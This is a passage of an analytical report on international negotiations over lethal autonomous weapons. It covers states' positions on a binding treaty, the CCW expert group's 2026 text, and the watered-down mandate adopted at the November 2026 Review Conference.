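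Acheson reports that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested larger and more inclusive datasets as a remedy, or asking AI companies to correct their algorithms. Acheson, who supports a ban on weapons that target people, objected that larger datasets would give armies and police more personal data without people's consent. The campaign group Privacy International also raised the issue of consent at the meeting. Better data could reduce mistaken identifications, but it would not help against a government that deliberately targets an ethnic group, and could make that government's weapons more effective.

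The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of these weapons, added that generative AI produces false outputs that developers can manage but not eliminate. This matters for systems that use generative AI to interpret information or recommend targets, but matters little for a weapon that uses fixed rules to recognise a radar signal.

### Armed groups and proliferation

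Of the five sessions, the one on security drew the most states. Many of them, particularly from the global South, stressed that autonomous weapons could spread quickly to armed groups and feared a wider gap between strong and weak armies, according to *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Sierra Leone, which endured a civil war in the 1990s, warned that errors by autonomous systems could set off "escalations that no human intended".

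The guiding principles of 2019 already mention acquisition by terrorists. The problem is difficult to address in a treaty because armed groups do not join treaties, so states would have to control exports, secure their stockpiles and prevent diversion. In their replies to the Secretary-General, some governments had suggested using existing export-control arrangements, while others insisted that technology transfers not be unduly restricted. Poorer states can have reasons to hold both views, as they may suffer most from proliferation and also depend most on imported technology.

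### The record and the effect on Geneva

Delegations did not negotiate a text at the meeting. UNODA's page has the briefings, the closing remarks of a senior UNODA official, several civil society statements, the joint statement read by Australia, and written statements from only six individual states: Austria, Costa Rica, Germany, Iran, Kiribati and Sierra Leone. For much of what other delegations said, the most accessible written sources are accounts by campaigners, who chose quotations that supported a treaty.

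In a speech published in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) later argued that the consultations had allowed the chair of the Geneva expert group "to absorb a more diverse and comprehensive view". There is little sign of this in the Geneva draft. The group was already considering measures against bias, which in den Bosch mentioned in his briefing before the New York debate on technology began. The consultations had no immediate effect on the group's treatment of human rights. Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW Group of Governmental Experts online consultations* (2025) that a background paper for the group still discussed human control only as a matter of compliance with IHL, and that the rolling text was similarly narrow.

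## The arguments over a treaty and over where to negotiate it

Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need binding new rules and about where to negotiate them. Austria wants a treaty and has asked the CCW to negotiate one, although a single party can block the result there. Many campaigners also want a treaty but would move the negotiations out of the CCW. Russia opposes a treaty even in the CCW, which it insists is the only suitable forum.

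### The case for binding rules

Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument. Austria gave its reasons in September 2026 at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's Review Conference, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Its delegate said that humans must always remain in control of these weapons and that states needed legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". After ten years of talks, Austria saw no point in another mandate only to discuss the subject.

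People who use an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, according to the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. This is a serious problem under IHL, because an attacker must judge beforehand whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

Supporters also argue that rules will be harder to agree on once these weapons are common. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's disarmament ambassador, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

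Brazil and Mexico joined Austria in October 2026 in proposing a binding protocol to the CCW, so the leading treaty supporters were still working within its consensus rule. It is mostly campaigners who have called for a forum without a veto. When the previous Review Conference failed to start negotiations in 2021, they compared the situation to the one that had produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties, in a statement on the website of UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN.

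### The case against new law

Russia explained its opposition on 1 November 2023, just before the First Committee voted on Austria's first draft resolution. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly (2023), its delegate, Belousov, said that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be updated", so states should address any concerns by implementing it faithfully. He added that the weapons could do some tasks better and with fewer errors than human operators, and that they were useful for defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines. He criticised the draft for dwelling on risks, human rights and ethics. Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium.

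Belousov called the Geneva expert group "the only and best forum" because all the key states developing the technology take part and the group balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests. He said the 2019 guiding principles had reaffirmed this view, but that overstates the principles' support for the CCW.

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but opposed starting treaty negotiations because it considered them premature. It had joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in submitting draft articles on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and its delegate said states had to do that work before they could "responsibly" negotiate a binding instrument. She also rejected any process parallel to the CCW. By November 2026 the American position was closer to Russia's. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that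 on the first day of the Review Conference the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Israel, along with Russia and the United States, as an arms producer opposed to binding rules. All three voted against the Assembly's resolution in October 2026. Like Russia, Israel has argued that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian benefits.

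India's position is harder to classify because it backed the 2025 resolution but not its mention of negotiations. At the 2023 meeting, it abstained on the landmine treaty resolution and praised the CCW's protocol on mines for taking account of "the legitimate defence requirements of States, especially those with long borders". This suggests that India shares Russia's preference for a forum that gives weight to military needs, though it does not seem to share Russia's outright rejection of new rules.

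### The states that prefer Geneva

The fullest case for staying in the CCW is the joint statement that Australia read out at the New York consultations in May 2025 on behalf of 21 states. Seventeen were European, including Britain, France and Germany, and the others were Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. In the text, given in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the states said that the expert group had done years of work and had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise. They said that a process elsewhere "would take us backwards rather than forwards", and that the group had the best chance of an outcome all states could accept. They pointed out that non-parties could attend as observers and invited them to join the convention. The statement takes no position on whether the outcome should be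 binding, which probably made it easier for governments with different views to sign.

Britain, France and Germany showed by their votes in the Assembly in November 2025 that they were willing to negotiate before settling that question. Stanciuc reports that a year later France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States were resisting binding rules. Negotiating first lets governments find out which rules they can accept before they commit to a treaty. But it also postpones the hardest decision, and under the consensus rule any opponent can still block it then.

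Iran also objected to the Assembly's approach in 2023, for different reasons. It complained that the draft left "lethal autonomous weapons" undefined, brought human rights into a disarmament text and mentioned a conference that had excluded some states.

For several years China has called for rules but said little about their legal form. At the 2021 Review Conference its ambassador, Li Song, said rules were needed to stop AI becoming a tool of war or hegemony, and urged great powers to show restraint, according to the South China Morning Post. In September 2026 China told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not say whether the rules should be binding. Its position is therefore closer to that of the 21 states than to Russia's, although insisting on consensus also protects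 China's veto.

### Whether existing law is clear enough

Russia and the treaty's supporters agree that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The United Nations and ICRC objected in 2023 that states can read the law's general rules differently, and Russia's position illustrates this. Its delegate said in September 2026 that human control was important for complying with IHL, but that each state should decide what form it takes. One army could then require an operator to approve every target, while another could count programming the weapon beforehand as control, and both could claim to be following the law.

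The American argument of 2023 also implied that the law needed clarifying, since that was the purpose of the draft articles. The argument was a reasonable one for delay then, but it is weaker now that the expert group, with American agreement, has adopted a text on how the law applies.

However, states could also clarify the law through voluntary guidelines. This would probably be faster than a treaty, but any government could ignore the guidelines without breaking a legal obligation. Some of what treaty supporters want would also be new law rather than clarification. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but IHL does not forbid an attack on an enemy soldier merely because a machine selected the target. Supporters of that ban therefore have to defend it on moral grounds or with evidence of harm.

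Russia's position, as Belousov put it in 2023, is that the principles of humanity and the demands of public conscience cannot be the sole condition for restricting a weapon. Public opinion seems to favour restrictions. In a survey by Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. But general support for a treaty does not show which weapons people would ban.

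The claim that machines make fewer errors is plausible for some tasks, such as intercepting missiles. It is a better argument against a moratorium than against the two-tier approach, which would still allow weapons that operators can predict and control.

### The text of September 2026

Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil told the expert group on behalf of 42 states that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and that they were ready to start negotiating within the CCW. Automated Decision Research counted 46 states that had taken this position by the end of the year. Another 26 did so in March 2026, when the African parties to the CCW also stressed their support for a binding instrument. Four more joined at the group's last session, bringing the total to 76.

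The states that speak most in the group are more divided. Of the 26 most active at the formal meetings in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

Every party, including Russia and the United States, accepted the expert group's final text. The group's chair, in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the group had adopted the report on Friday 4 September. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, gives the date as Saturday 5 September, perhaps because the session ran past midnight or because the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement that day.

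According to in den Bosch, the agreed elements describe what LAWS are and affirm that IHL applies to them. They require human judgement and control to ensure that the weapons are used lawfully, and measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life and preserve accountability. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how work should continue.

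In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate said the text was "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and the group had deleted important paragraphs. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an organisation that advocates a treaty, blamed the United States and Russia in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026).

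Because of these changes, the 76 states' support does not automatically extend to the final text. They had endorsed versions under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the last session. The ICRC (2026) working paper for that session does not automatically apply to the final text either. It called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations but noted that a binding instrument would need several more elements.

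### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate expired in 2026, so the Review Conference had to decide what would follow. The seven states that made the October proposal were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on autonomous weapons, had proposed a slower timetable.

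| Proposal | Result | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 |
| United States | Optional guidelines | Five more years of talks |
| Decision of 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal status | Expert group to report in 2028 |

Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in Global Issues' *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) that the dispute was over the EU's right to speak. Delegates got around the Russian veto by meeting informally all week, but Russia kept out observers, including the EU. This weakens the 21 states' argument that non-parties can take part in Geneva, since one government was able to exclude them.

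Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98, about half the UN's membership. This support did not decide the outcome, and Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes a draft mandate that became weaker at almost every stage. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the chair's text mentioned a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Treaty supporters then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

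At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both had been removed. Under the final mandate, states are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. A later CCW meeting could still adopt the result as a binding protocol, but only if no party objects.

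The change of verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. Dropping "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was a bigger loss, because nothing in the new wording commits states to banning or limiting any weapon. The mandate still goes a step further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group was to formulate only "elements of an instrument".

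Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Before the conference it had urged states to reject any mandate that did not specify a protocol, calling such a result "a meaningless waste of resources".

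Treaty supporters accepted one anyway. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters had feared leaving with nothing, and Meyer had said publicly that failure would be "terrible for the world". Their choice kept the major powers in the talks, but it probably made leaving the CCW before 2028 harder to justify. Løvold concluded instead that states serious about protecting people must now pursue rules elsewhere.

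Experience since 2025 suggests that consensus talks can produce a shared description of the problem and a list of sensible precautions. They have not produced a prohibition that Russia or the United States opposes, and the consensus rule makes such a prohibition almost impossible. The CCW's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

### A treaty without the main military powers

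The usual precedents for negotiating outside the CCW are the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munition treaty. Groups of willing states negotiated both, the second in the Norwegian-led Oslo Process. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty made in the same way might bind mainly the states least likely to build such weapons.

Some governments also object to treaties that others wrote without them. Egypt told the First Committee in 2023 that the cluster munition treaty was "selective and imbalanced", and that its drafters had tailored the definition to suit what certain states produced. Cuba said it could not give up landmines while it faced American hostility.

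Supporters of the precedents reply that a treaty can influence states that never join. Votes in the UN General Assembly in November 2023 give this claim some support. The annual resolution on the landmine treaty passed by 161 votes to 1, and the one on cluster munitions by 139 to 1. Russia cast the only vote against each, while China voted for both. India, which has not joined the landmine treaty, said it had a moratorium on exporting landmines.

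But it is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the treaties. Egypt said it had limited its production and export of landmines since the 1980s, before the treaty existed. India stopped making undetectable mines to comply with a CCW protocol, which supports the case for the consensus forum.

In March 2026 ThePrint noted that European states had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty over Russian threats. States with a hostile neighbour may find it equally hard to keep to limits on autonomous weapons that the neighbour has not accepted. Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but some drones can switch between remote control and autonomous operation, and inspectors may be unable to tell by looking at them which mode an army uses in combat.

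A treaty without the major powers could still stop its members from buying or exporting prohibited systems and give them a common standard for their own forces. It would do much less to protect people in a war where neither side had joined.

Supporters would also need to keep their coalition together. The states that backed the rolling text asked for negotiations within the CCW, and some of them might not follow Austria out of it. States that support one weapons treaty also may not support another. Brazil, a leader of the current effort, abstained on the cluster munition resolution in 2023. Rauf thinks a new Oslo Process will depend on whether the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce meaningful results and, if they do not, on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to negotiate elsewhere.
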